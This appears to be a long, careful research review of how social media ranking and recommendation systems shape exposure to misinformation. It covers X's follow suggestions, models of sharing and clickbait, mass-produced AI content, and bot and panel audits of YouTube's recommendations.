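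The results also come from one platform over one summer. The shift in attitudes appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid notes that the study covered only people who already used X often, so it doesn't show how ranking would affect newcomers. Newcomers might be more susceptible, since each new follow would make up a larger share of the accounts they follow.

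X has also changed its ranking since 2023. In July 2026, it began boosting posts between people who follow each other, according to *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026). That month it also fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts users didn't follow (MediaPost, 2026). Both changes probably give users fewer chances to discover new accounts, which would weaken the effect of recommendations on whom they follow.

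### Following and unfollowing in other studies

Users also choose accounts to follow on their own, which can reduce a recommender's influence. *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019) describes an experiment that varied the accounts Twitter suggested to new users. The variations produced significantly different networks among people who followed all 20 suggestions, but the networks barely differed among those who went on to follow 30 accounts, because these users had added accounts of their own. An early recommendation may therefore matter less as a follow list grows, unless the accounts it introduced post unusually often or lead the user to similar ones.

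Following an account can also change which other accounts' posts appear in a ranked feed. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022), researchers ran pairs of automated accounts and had one of each pair follow a creator. The follow changed what TikTok recommended. In one pair, the account that followed a creator didn't follow three of the four creators it saw most often. The researchers suggest that these three resembled the creators it did follow. One follow could therefore lead to recommendations for several similar accounts.

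*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports two field experiments, with 494 and 1,133 participants. Paying Twitter users to unfollow highly partisan influencers improved their feelings towards the other party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and the effects lasted at least six months. This supports the claim that followed accounts influence people over long periods. The experiments don't show that a recommender led people to those influencers, and they measured hostility, which didn't change in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

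Joining a Facebook group or subscribing to a YouTube channel could have similarly lasting effects, since each adds a continuing source of posts. But these experiments tested only the effects of following accounts, and a group may work differently because its members also talk to each other.

### Whether new follows bring more falsehoods

Gauthier and colleagues measured political content and attitudes, but not the accuracy of posts or the reliability of their sources. The ranked feed showed fewer posts from news outlets and more from activists, but this does not necessarily mean that accuracy declined, because activists can be accurate and some news outlets are unreliable.

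Newly followed accounts raise a user's exposure to misleading content if a larger share of their posts is misleading than in the rest of the feed, and lower it if the share is smaller. Suppose 2% of the posts in someone's chronological feed are misleading, and newly followed accounts then supply 10 of every 100 posts. If 10% of those accounts' posts are misleading, the misleading share of the feed rises to 2.8%. If only 1% are, it falls to 1.9%.

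To find out whether the result applies to misleading content, researchers would need to compare the accuracy of posts from newly followed accounts with that of posts from accounts the same people already followed. They would also need to track, over months rather than weeks, how long people keep following the new accounts and how often those accounts' posts appear on their screens.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, made part of this comparison for Who to Follow, the panel in which Twitter suggested accounts. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, they created 20 automated accounts, each of which began by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed everyone the panel suggested. The other half followed accounts that their existing follows had retweeted, which imitates how people find new accounts without a recommender. Duskin and colleagues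 also sampled real followers of the same candidates. They then checked everything the followed accounts posted in election week against a catalogue of false and misleading stories about the election:

| First account followed | Followed suggestions | Followed retweeted accounts | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidate | 0.076% | 0.065% | 0.11% |
| Republican candidate | 0.21% | 0.74% | 0.62% |

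Accounts that started with a Republican had less than a third as much potential exposure to misleading posts when they followed Twitter's suggestions as when they followed retweeted accounts. A likely reason is that the suggestions were less partisan. Twenty percent of the accounts found through suggestions were right-leaning, compared with 79% of those found through retweets. For accounts that started with a Democrat, the choice between suggestions and retweets made little difference to potential exposure.

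People who turn off recommendations still discover accounts through friends' reposts, and in this audit, discovering accounts this way was sometimes worse. But the audit used only about five automated accounts in each group, which accepted every suggestion and never liked or posted anything, and its catalogue covered only election stories. Who to Follow is also a separate system from the ranked feed that Gauthier and colleagues studied, so one could steer people away from misleading accounts while the other steered them towards some. Other designs might do worse. Duskin and colleagues cite a simulation by Tommasel and Menczer in which recommenders that favoured diverse connections suggested more accounts that spread misinformation.

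In *The Elite Effect*, Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) used a mobile app to hide politicians' posts from the X feeds of randomly chosen users. Those users became less susceptible to misinformation and shared less material from low-credibility sources. The accounts people see can therefore affect what they believe. But the app hid posts whether or not a recommendation had led the user to the politician, so the experiment tests the effect of seeing those accounts, not how people came to follow them.

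## How sharers and creators respond to what the ranking rewards

People decide what to share and post partly by guessing how others will react. A ranking policy affects those reactions because it determines who sees a post, so over time it can change what people share and create. In *A Model of Online Misinformation*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius (2024) analyze the effect on sharing, assuming that users guess rationally and that the platform picks whichever audience produces the most shares.

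### Sharing, ignoring and calling out

For each article, the platform picks the first reader and sets the chance that a share by any one user will reach any other. The first reader then shares the article, ignores it or "dislikes" it, for example by leaving a critical comment. If they share it, the people who receive it face the same choice. The article stops spreading along a path once someone ignores or dislikes it.

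Readers can see which side an article supports and how reliable its source seems, but not whether it is true. They estimate that with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence. An article therefore seems more credible to people who already agree with it, even though everyone reasons correctly. Each reader then compares three payoffs:

- Ignoring the article is worth 0.
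- Disliking it costs some effort, and brings a reward if the article is misleading.
- Sharing it brings a reward if the article is true and a penalty if it is misleading. The sharer also gains something for each contact who reshares it and loses something for each contact who dislikes it.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, readers share articles they find credible enough, dislike those they find suspicious enough, and ignore the rest. Their decisions reinforce each other. If others become more willing to share, each sharer can expect more reshares, so readers with more doubts about the article start sharing it too. The same happens if others become less willing to criticise. One article can therefore have two stable outcomes, one with a lot of sharing and one with little. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the outcome with the most sharing when they analyse the platform's choice.

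### How the platform picks an audience

In an example adapted from the paper, half of a platform's users lean right and half lean left. An article supports a right-wing position. Right-leaning users think the position has an 80% chance of being correct, and left-leaning users think it has a 20% chance. True articles always support the correct position, while misleading ones support either side equally often.

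A user gains 1 by sharing a true article and loses 1 by sharing a misleading one. The user also gains 0.3 times the fraction of people on the platform who reshare the article, and loses 0.3 times the fraction who dislike it. A user who dislikes an article loses 0.67, and also gains 1 if the article is misleading.

Suppose a third of the articles from this source are true. A right-leaning reader estimates the chance that this one is true as:

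(1/3 × 0.8) ÷ (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.5) = 44%

For a left-leaning reader, the same calculation gives 17%, which is low enough to make disliking the article worthwhile. Before counting other people's reactions, sharing is worth 0.44 − 0.56, or about −0.11, to a right-leaning user. If the platform mixes the two groups, a right-leaning sharer can expect as many dislikes as reshares. These cancel out, so the value of sharing stays negative and nobody shares the article.

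If the platform instead shows the article only to right-leaning users, each of them can expect reshares from half the platform, worth 0.15, and no dislikes. Sharing is now worth about 0.04, so they all share the article, but only because each expects the others to. If each expected the others to ignore it, sharing would still be worth −0.11.

The best audience depends on the source's reliability:

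| Articles from this source that are true | Right-leaning estimate | Left-leaning estimate | Users who share if groups are mixed | Users who share if groups are separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 35% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 33% | 44% | 17% | 0% | 50% |
| 50% | 62% | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| 67% | 76% | 44% | 100% | 50% |

Separating the groups protects sharers from critics but limits how far the article can spread. Protection matters more for an unreliable article, because critics would otherwise deter people from sharing it. A reliable article has few critics, so separation only reduces its readership. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally when the platform can identify users' politics precisely enough. Below some level of reliability, the platform gets the most sharing by cutting off the people most opposed to the article, which creates a filter bubble. Above that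 level, connecting everyone works best.

The cutoff rises as society becomes more polarised. In the example, mixing the groups works better than separating them when at least 57% of the source's articles are true. If the groups' initial beliefs were 90% and 10% instead of 80% and 20%, the cutoff would be 73%. More divisive articles, whose message depends more on whether they are true, also raise the cutoff.

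The argument has a limit, shown in the top row of the table. If a source is unreliable enough, even sympathetic readers won't share its articles, so no choice of audience makes them spread. In this model, less reliable articles spread less, other things equal. Falsehoods go viral only when they are also sensational, meaning that sharers gain more from each reshare.

In the model, moderation can increase exposure to misleading articles. When users know that moderators remove some misleading articles, they trust the remaining ones more, and the platform may then gain by showing those to everyone. In one of the paper's examples, an article that is probably misleading reaches half of users without moderation. If moderators remove 40% of misleading articles, the other 60% reach everyone, so the average share of users that a misleading article reaches rises from 50% to 60%. Removing more than half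 of them reduces exposure.

### Testing the assumptions

Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies suggesting that people want to share accurate news, enjoy getting reshares, lose standing when they share falsehoods, and criticise misleading posts. These studies support including each payoff in the model, but they don't establish its size, which affects the results. In the example, if reshares by everyone were worth 0.2 instead of 0.3, right-leaning users wouldn't share the article from the 33% source even among themselves.

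The model also requires users to know how the platform picks audiences. Its users share more boldly in a filter bubble because they realise that critics won't see the post. Real users rarely know this, although they could learn it gradually from the lack of criticism.

A bigger problem is that the model's platform counts only shares as engagement. Actual scoring formulas often reward replies, including hostile ones. A company that ranks by predicted replies may gain by showing an article to the people most likely to object to it, which is the opposite of a filter bubble. Epstein and colleagues found a negative correlation on X between users' values and the values its ranking favoured, which looks more like this pattern than a filter bubble. The filter-bubble result is therefore more plausible for a platform that mainly rewards resharing than for one that mainly rewards replies.

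Finally, the articles in the model simply exist. Nobody decides to write one because it will spread.

### Quality and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model that decision. Several creators compete for a user's attention, and each chooses how much to invest in quality, *q*, and in gimmicks, *g*, such as a sensational headline. In the simplest version:

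engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γ × g

benefit to the user = q − g ÷ t + α

A unit of gimmicks costs a creator γ, which is less than a unit of quality costs. The user's tolerance for gimmicks is t, and an item made with no effort gives the user a benefit of α. The user would refuse any item with a benefit below zero, so the platform recommends the item with the highest engagement among the rest. A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends their item.

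In this model, gimmicks are an easier way to raise engagement than quality, so creators add them until users are about to leave. To add more, creators have to improve quality first, so quality and clickbait rise together. If t is 1 and α is 0, for example, users tolerate exactly one unit of gimmicks per unit of quality, and the highest-quality item also has the most clickbait.

Immorlica and colleagues prove this result only for the case where gimmicks take resources to produce and all users are equally tolerant of them. If tolerance varies, quality and gimmicks rise together among items aimed at the same type of user, but not necessarily across the whole platform. For example, a low-quality video aimed at very tolerant viewers may contain more gimmicks than a high-quality one aimed at less tolerant viewers.

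Users must also notice and dislike the gimmicks, and this condition is the most likely to fail for misleading content. An exaggerated headline may annoy readers, but readers who believe a false story have no reason to leave because of it. If creators can raise engagement with falsehoods that users don't detect, the model doesn't require them to compensate by adding quality.

Immorlica and colleagues measured the correlation between quality and gimmicks in Twitter posts, using a survey by Milli and colleagues in which 1,730 people rated posts from their ranked and chronological feeds. They used the number of likes as a measure of quality and the author's apparent anger as a measure of gimmicks. In the ranked feed, the correlation was 0.13 overall, 0.09 for political posts and 0.05 for other posts. In the chronological feed, it was 0.14 for political posts and indistinguishable from zero for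 other posts.

These figures only weakly support the model. Likes are a form of engagement, so angry posts could attract more of them because they are angry, whatever their quality. The overall correlation in the ranked feed is also higher than the correlation for either type of post, which suggests it partly reflects political posts being both angrier and more popular than others.

### When cheaper clickbait improves quality

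In the model, making the ranking easier to exploit also improves what users see, because creators spend less on gimmicks and more on quality. With two creators, t at 1 and α at 0 as before, competition leads the winner to spend 2/3 on average. If gimmicks are free, all of that goes into quality, which averages 0.67. If gimmicks cost half as much as quality, every unit of quality comes with half a unit of spending on gimmicks, and average quality falls to 0.44. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would waste less effort working out how to exploit them.

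This is a weak basis for policy because it assumes that all users are equally tolerant. The same paper constructs cases where gimmicks are free and there are many types of user. Creators then each target one small group and have little reason to invest in quality. With ten types, average quality is at most 0.10, while a platform that could rank directly by quality would still get 0.67.

Users can do badly even when quality is high. If α is 1 and gimmicks take no effort, creators competing for equally tolerant users add gimmicks until the benefit to users is zero. With random recommendations, creators would have no reason to make any effort, and users would get a benefit of 1. In some cases with two types of user, however, users are better off with engagement ranking than with random recommendations.

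We also can't assume that quality raises engagement. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) measured how deeply videos present information and scored lists from 13 recommenders on this depth. The lists did well on engagement but scored close to random selection on depth. Creators of short videos apparently can't expect these systems to reward them for adding substance, though a deep video isn't necessarily accurate or enjoyable.

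### Learning from likes

Creators can adapt to a ranking policy without working out a strategy, by repeating whatever got a good response last time. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again later, and experiments with 240 participants supported the conclusion that this feedback caused the increase. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to the feedback and seemed to follow the group's norms instead.

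Sharers can learn in the same way. In studies with 2,476 participants, Ceylan, Anderson and Wood (2023, *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*) found that the 15% with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30–40% of the false news shared. These people also shared stories that challenged their own politics, which is hard to reconcile with the careful calculation that Acemoglu and colleagues assume. Rewards for accuracy, however, led participants to form sharing habits that depended more on whether a story was true.

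Both papers are about feedback from other people, and a ranking policy influences how much of it each post gets. Neither experimentally changed a platform's ranking to see whether people posted differently.

In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used software that detects AI writing to score 995,629 LinkedIn posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a post scored 0.1 higher than the same author's other posts, it received 1.5% more engagement on average. Most of this difference came from higher-scoring posts being longer and containing fewer links. AI-assisted posts were also more likely to ask readers to comment, and posts that did so received roughly 60% more comments.

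Wu and colleagues then followed 44,936 authors over time, for a median of 123 days each, and compared the first and second halves of each author's record:

| Change in author's use of AI | Engagement per post | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.1 | +5.6% | +10.7% |
| Changed by less than 0.02 | +1.9% | −5.7% |
| Fell by at least 0.1 | −6.4% | +4.5% |

These authors had an incentive to use more AI, but the study doesn't show that they responded to it. People who put more effort into LinkedIn might adopt AI and gain engagement at the same time. Authors who cut back on AI also posted more often, so AI can't fully explain the increase in posting. A better test of learning would be whether authors used more AI after an AI-assisted post did unexpectedly well. The study also didn't measure quality or accuracy.

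### Supply can worsen without any measured change in belief

In the commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (November 2026), Clementson applies this kind of learning to a whole platform. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post notice which ones spread, and the supply of messages gradually changes for everyone. Clementson argues that this can happen even if experiments find no short-term effect on users' beliefs. Munger made a similar argument in response to Meta's 2020 election experiments, and suggested that the audience's influence on producers is by far the largest effect of social media.

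Experiments that compare ranked and chronological feeds can miss how ranking changes what creators post. Suppose 4% of posts in a platform's chronological feed are misleading, compared with 4.4% in its ranked feed. Researchers who randomly assign people to the two feeds will measure amplification of 1.1. Over the next two years, creators learn what the ranking rewards, and the figures double to 8% and 8.8%. If the researchers repeat the experiment, they will get 1.1 again. Ranking has raised exposure from 4% to 8.8%, but neither experiment could detect most of the increase because it occurred in both feeds.

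Although these experiments are compatible with creators adapting to the ranking, they aren't evidence of it, because the results would have been the same if creators hadn't adapted at all. A worse supply of content also doesn't necessarily mean more false beliefs. A 2026 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, reported in AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% without measurably changing belief in false claims.

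To confirm that posts are becoming less accurate, researchers would need to know what people post, because what feeds display also depends on ranking. They could take a random sample of all public posts every month for several years and have people rate the posts' accuracy. To find out whether ranking is responsible, a platform could apply a different scoring formula to the posts of randomly chosen creators and see whether those creators began to post differently. Some of the effect would spread to the comparison group, because creators copy each other. Changing the formula in different countries at different times would capture more of the effect.

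X has cut the weight its ranking gives to replies and begun labeling posts that fish for them, which allows an easier but weaker test. If Clementson is right, people should start writing fewer such posts within months. A drop in the number that appear in feeds wouldn't be enough to show this, because the new rules demote those posts directly.

Researchers would also need to track individual accounts, because the share of false posts can rise even if no account learns to post a different kind of content. Suppose 100 accounts post equally often, and 10 of them post only falsehoods while the other 90 post none. If those 10 double their output and the others keep posting at the same rate, the share of false posts rises from 10% to 18%.

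### Mass production with AI

Mass-producing content for traffic predates generative AI. *After One-Click Video* (2026) cites a company that in 2009 was producing more than 4,000 articles and videos a day and paying freelancers $15 to $20 for each, which comes to at least $60,000 a day. Generative AI has made it much cheaper to increase output, because AI tools can now research, write, illustrate and schedule posts with little human work.

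Posting many videos is profitable because a few hits can cover the cost of many failures. If each video has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going viral, a creator who posts 10 videos has about a 1% chance of at least one hit, while a creator who posts 1,000 has about a 63% chance. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) call this a "brute force" approach to the algorithm and note that creators can profit from it through platforms' payments for popular content.

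Immorlica and colleagues' model leaves out mass publishing, because each creator in it makes a single item. Taken alone, its result about gimmicks that are easy to produce would imply that AI improves quality by making clickbait easier to produce. This may not hold when one person can publish thousands of items.

A large increase in new videos can also make it harder for a platform to find the good ones. Platforms often show a new video to a small trial audience before deciding whether to recommend it widely. If a platform splits a million trial views evenly among 1,000 new videos, each gets 1,000 views, enough to estimate a 5% click rate with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. With 10,000 new videos, each gets 100 views and the standard error rises to 2.2 points, so luck has more effect on which videos pass. The problem is worse if producers design videos to pass the trial. In a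 simple model in *After One-Click Video*, good content falls to about 7% of the top recommendation pool when new content triples and all the added videos just meet the platform's targets. The model's parameters are illustrative, so the 7% isn't a forecast.

### How much AI content appears in feeds

People often call mass-produced, low-quality AI content "AI slop". Most measurements of it come from Kapwing, which sells video-editing software. Down (2025) reports in *Going down the tubes* that Kapwing looked at 15,000 of the world's most popular YouTube channels and found 278 that carried nothing but AI slop. Kapwing estimated that these channels together earned about $117 million a year, an average of $420,000 each. That is a strong incentive to produce more, although earnings probably vary widely between channels.

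Kapwing also created a new YouTube account and classified 104 of the first 500 short videos in its feed (21%) as AI slop. None of the first 16 videos were AI slop, but the proportion then climbed steadily, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. In May 2026, Kapwing repeated the test on TikTok and classified 294 of the first 500 videos (59%) as AI slop (*The TikTok AI Slop Report*).

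Each figure comes from a single new account. TikTok's feed depends partly on location and language, so another account might have been shown a very different mix. The counters also had to judge what was slop, and they included any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, even though some are carefully made. The Next Web's *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* suggests that TikTok's controls haven't meaningfully reduced slop, but one measurement can't show whether the amount has risen or fallen.

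The tests also don't show whether ranking favours AI content. If 59% of TikTok's eligible uploads were slop, a feed that picked videos at random would give the same result. By November 2025, TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated, which suggests that supply accounts for at least part of the 59%. Measuring amplification would require the percentage of slop among all eligible videos, which only TikTok could calculate.

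Stanusch and colleagues examined search results instead of feeds, because a feed depends heavily on what its user has watched before. In June 2025, they checked the top 30 results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. About a quarter of TikTok's results contained AI-generated images or video, and accounts that specialise in automated AI content had posted more than 80% of those. Only about half carried an AI label. Instagram's results contained far fewer AI posts, only 13 in total. The TikTok results are consistent with a fairly small group of producers supplying most of the AI content, at least for these hashtags.

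### Low quality and falsehood

None of these figures measures misleading content. A badly animated cartoon may contain no factual claims, and an AI-narrated history video may be accurate. Slop can also be false, as in a counting lesson for small children, described by Kapwing, in which the numbers don't match the cookies on screen. Kapwing also classified about a third of the videos it sampled from health and science hashtags as slop, but it didn't check how many made false claims.

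Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, studied falsehood directly. They collected about 150,000 pairs of posts and Community Notes from X, in which the note called an image or video misleading, and used keywords and an AI model to classify the type of deception:

| Type of deception | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real material with a false description | 60.2% | 75.6% |
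| Edited material | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated material | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Most visual deception on X therefore did not involve AI, perhaps because reposting an old photograph with a false caption is even easier than generating a new one. But notes about AI-generated material have increased steadily, with jumps after the release of popular image and video generators. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common in the top 1% of posts by engagement as in the whole collection, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common.

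This doesn't establish that X's ranking favoured AI fakes. The collection contains only posts that someone wrote a note about, and note writers may overlook AI fakes until they become popular. AI-generated posts did take longer to receive their first note. One contributor's judgement was also enough to include a post, and raters agreed on a note for only about three posts in ten.

Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated fakes attracted relatively more likes, while real material with false captions attracted relatively more replies and reposts. A ranking formula that weights replies heavily may therefore reward miscaptioning real material more than generating fakes.

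## What audits find when they follow recommendations over time

In 2018, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in The New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She described videos about jogging leading to videos about ultramarathons, and videos of Donald Trump's rallies leading to white supremacist rants. Many people call this a rabbit hole, meaning a sequence of recommendations that grows more extreme as the viewer follows it. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, distinguish it from a filter bubble, which needn't escalate. The simulations of retraining and changing tastes showed that rabbit holes and filter bubbles are both possible, but not whether they happen on real platforms.

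### Bots, panels and experiments

A sock-puppet audit uses automated accounts that imitate users and record what the platform recommends to them. Researchers control everything the accounts watch, so if groups of accounts differ only in their viewing history and consistently receive different recommendations, the history must be responsible. But the accounts follow a script, so the audit shows only what the platform would recommend to a person who behaved the same way.

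A panel study follows what real people choose to watch, often for months. But an ordinary browsing log omits the videos that the platform offered and the person ignored, and it can't show what the same person would have watched with different recommendations. Someone who watches more conspiracy videos every month might be following YouTube's suggestions, or might have joined a forum whose members post links to such videos.

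In an experiment, researchers change the recommendations for a randomly chosen group and compare that group with the rest. The comparison supports a causal claim, as it did for Gauthier and colleagues on X, but only about the change the researchers made and the period they studied.

### Entering and leaving a misinformation bubble

Most audits of YouTube label videos by their politics. Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021), in *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, labelled them by whether they promoted a false claim. In March 2021 they ran 50 bots, ten for each of five conspiracy theories. Each bot watched 40 videos that promoted its theory, then 40 that debunked it. The researchers scored each recommended video as 1 if it promoted misinformation, −1 if it debunked it and 0 otherwise, and took the average. The score is therefore the share of promoting videos minus the share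 of debunking ones. For the top ten recommendations beside each video, the averages were:

| Topic | Start of the promoting videos | End of the promoting videos | End of the debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

Watching 40 conspiracy videos clearly worsened the recommendations for only two of the five topics. The share of recommended videos that promoted conspiracy theories rose from 14% to 43% for 9/11 and from 2% to 13% for vaccines. For the moon landing, the score improved, but not by a statistically significant amount.

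After the debunking videos, the share of promoting videos fell back to 13% for 9/11 and to zero for vaccines. The scores for chemtrails and the flat earth also improved significantly, but a better score doesn't always mean much less misinformation. For chemtrails, debunking videos rose from 3% to 19% of recommendations, while promoting videos, judging by the scores, fell only from about 8% to 4%.

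The recovery is also harder to interpret than the decline. Tomlein and colleagues collected these recommendations from the panel beside the video the bot was watching. At the start and end of the promoting phase, that video promoted a conspiracy theory, so the change between the two points reflects the bot's longer history. At the end of the debunking phase, the bot was watching a debunking video, which could have changed the panel by itself. In a longer analysis of the same bot runs, *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles* (2022), the team reports that recommendations improved suddenly once the bots switched to debunking videos, which suggests that the current video mattered a great deal. A person who then watched another 9/11 conspiracy video might have seen the old recommendations beside it.

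In search results, however, Tomlein and colleagues found no bubble, because the average score improved slightly during the promoting phase, from −0.39 to −0.42. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026) reports that other work on YouTube has found that viewing history can change the share of misinformation in search results, particularly for vaccines.

Tomlein and colleagues expected to find less misinformation than Hussein and others had found in a mid-2019 audit, because YouTube had since promised to act against harmful conspiracy theories. Overall, they found no significant change. Recommendations about the moon landing had improved, but among recommendations about vaccines, the share debunking misinformation had fallen from 29% to 9% and the share promoting it had risen from 1% to 8%.

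These changes may not be due to the ranking, because the supply of videos had changed too. The pandemic had brought many new videos about vaccines, one conspiracy channel was posting more about the flat earth, and Lana Del Rey had released a song with "Chemtrails" in its title. A repeated audit measures the combined effect of new videos and changes in ranking, unless the researchers can separate the two.

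### Following the up-next video

The 80 videos in that audit came from a fixed list, but testing for a rabbit hole requires a bot that follows the recommendations. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 sock puppets on 100 videos each, all from one of five political categories ranging from very left to very right. Each sock puppet then repeatedly took the up-next recommendation, as YouTube's autoplay does, and the researchers analysed the first 20 steps.

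They estimated a video's politics from the Twitter users who had shared it:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

Here R and L count how often those users followed well-known accounts on the right and on the left. If R is 30 and L is 10, the slant is 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The homepage strongly reflected the bots' training. The first recommendation was very right-wing for 65.5% of the very-right bots and very left-wing for 58.0% of the very-left bots. This is a partial filter bubble, since both groups also received some videos from the other side.

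Evidence of a rabbit hole was much weaker. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of like-minded videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for the very-right bots and from −0.75 to −0.79 for the very-left ones. That average covers only videos in the bot's own category, so it would not show whether such videos became more common. Their number stayed roughly stable for the very-left bots. For the very-right bots, very right-wing videos were 1.7 times as common after one step as at the start, and 1.3 times as common after 20. Their feeds moved to the right immediately and then partly back, which looks more like initial personalisation than steady escalation.

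Haroon and colleagues also measured how many recommendations came from a list of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as politically problematic. This share did grow, from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and then declined. About 36% of the bots received at least one such recommendation. That figure is much higher than the share because each bot received many recommendations. For example, someone who receives 20 recommendations, each with a 2% chance of coming from a listed channel, has a 33% chance of seeing at least one.

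The lists are a poor measure of misleading content. They include QAnon and conspiracy channels, but also categories called "Socialist" and "ReligiousConservative", and Haroon and colleagues didn't check the videos' claims. Their bots also followed every recommendation, which few people do.

### What real viewers watch

The recommender appears to play a smaller role in studies of real viewers. Hosseinmardi and others (2021) analysed web browsing by a large representative sample of Americans. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, people often reached political videos through links on other websites, and those who watched radical videos on YouTube tended to seek out similar material elsewhere. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) add that average viewing of radical content in such panels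 did not increase over the months or during a session.

In 2023, Chen and others studied a national sample whose members installed a browser extension. According to Liu and colleagues, few of them watched alternative or extremist channels, and those who did were often already subscribers. Viewers of these channels also tended to score higher on a measure of hostile sexism. In an earlier report that Haroon and colleagues quote, Chen's team found that racially resentful viewers of such channels also received recommendations for more videos from those channels.

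These patterns make it unlikely that YouTube was leading large numbers of uninterested people to extremist channels. They provide less information about how the small audience for those channels formed. People choose to subscribe, but they may have discovered the channel through a recommendation, just as users of X found accounts to follow through the ranked feed. A panel that begins after someone subscribes will record them as a loyal viewer without showing how they found the channel.

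### Replaying real viewing histories

Hosseinmardi and colleagues combined the two methods by having bots replay the histories of real people. The histories came from a panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. For each of 125 histories, four bots watched the same 60 videos that the real user had watched. One bot then continued with the user's next 60 videos. Of the other three, one always took the up-next video, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

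The researchers define a user's preference as:

preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive value means that the person watched more partisan videos than they would have by following the recommendations. The values were positive under all three rules, but they were small for people with centrist histories and larger for people who watched a lot of far-right content. Under the up-next rule, each additional far-right video in the first 60 raised the value by about 0.003, so ten would raise it by 0.03, more than a third of a standard deviation on the scale used. The values didn't grow meaningfully over the 60 steps, which the researchers take as evidence against escalation.

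They also tested how long old interests affect recommendations. Bots watched 30 videos from a far-right user's history and then switched to a centrist user's history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. When the bots had watched 120 far-right videos before switching, the homepage changed more slowly, but the sidebar changed just as quickly. This supports the suspicion, raised by Tomlein and colleagues' result, that the sidebar is a poor guide to what the platform has retained about a user. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, whereas a real person could take weeks to watch 30 videos.

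Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that YouTube's recommendations play, "if anything, a moderating role". Their data support the narrower claim that heavy viewers of far-right videos would watch fewer of them if they followed recommendations blindly. The data don't show what these people would watch without a recommender, because the replayed histories include videos they clicked on after YouTube recommended them. If months of recommendations had strengthened someone's interest in far-right politics, the formula would count the added interest as preference.

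The rule-following bots also don't seek out particular videos, as some people do. Suppose 2 of the 15 videos at the top of a homepage are far-right. A bot that picks at random will watch one of them 13% of the time, and a person who is looking for them will watch one every time. The method attributes the whole difference to the person, although the recommender supplied the videos that made the choice easy. The estimates cover only partisanship, measured by channel, on YouTube's desktop site in early 2023.

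### How the baseline changes the answer

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from their baselines. Suppose 2% of the videos that YouTube recommends to a new account come from conspiracy channels, but 15% do for a user with a particular history, and that user chooses such videos 30% of the time. The history has made these recommendations 7.5 times as common as they are for the new account, but following them would still halve the user's exposure compared with the user's own choices.

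Tomlein and colleagues compared bots with themselves at an earlier stage, and Haroon and colleagues compared bots with different histories, so both would report an increase in this example. Hosseinmardi and colleagues would report a reduction. Both results would be correct, but neither would show how many conspiracy videos the same person would watch on a version of YouTube without personalisation. A comparison with that version matters most for judging the recommender, and only YouTube could easily run it.

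Two studies of X reached seemingly contradictory results using different comparisons. In Li and Gao's data from 2024, low-credibility posts received far fewer impressions than mainstream ones. Giulio Corsi's *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, published in 2024, used about 2.7 million posts on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. It compared low-credibility posts with other posts that had similar engagement and came from accounts with similar numbers of followers. On this comparison the low-credibility posts received more impressions, mainly because of highly engaging posts from accounts with many followers.

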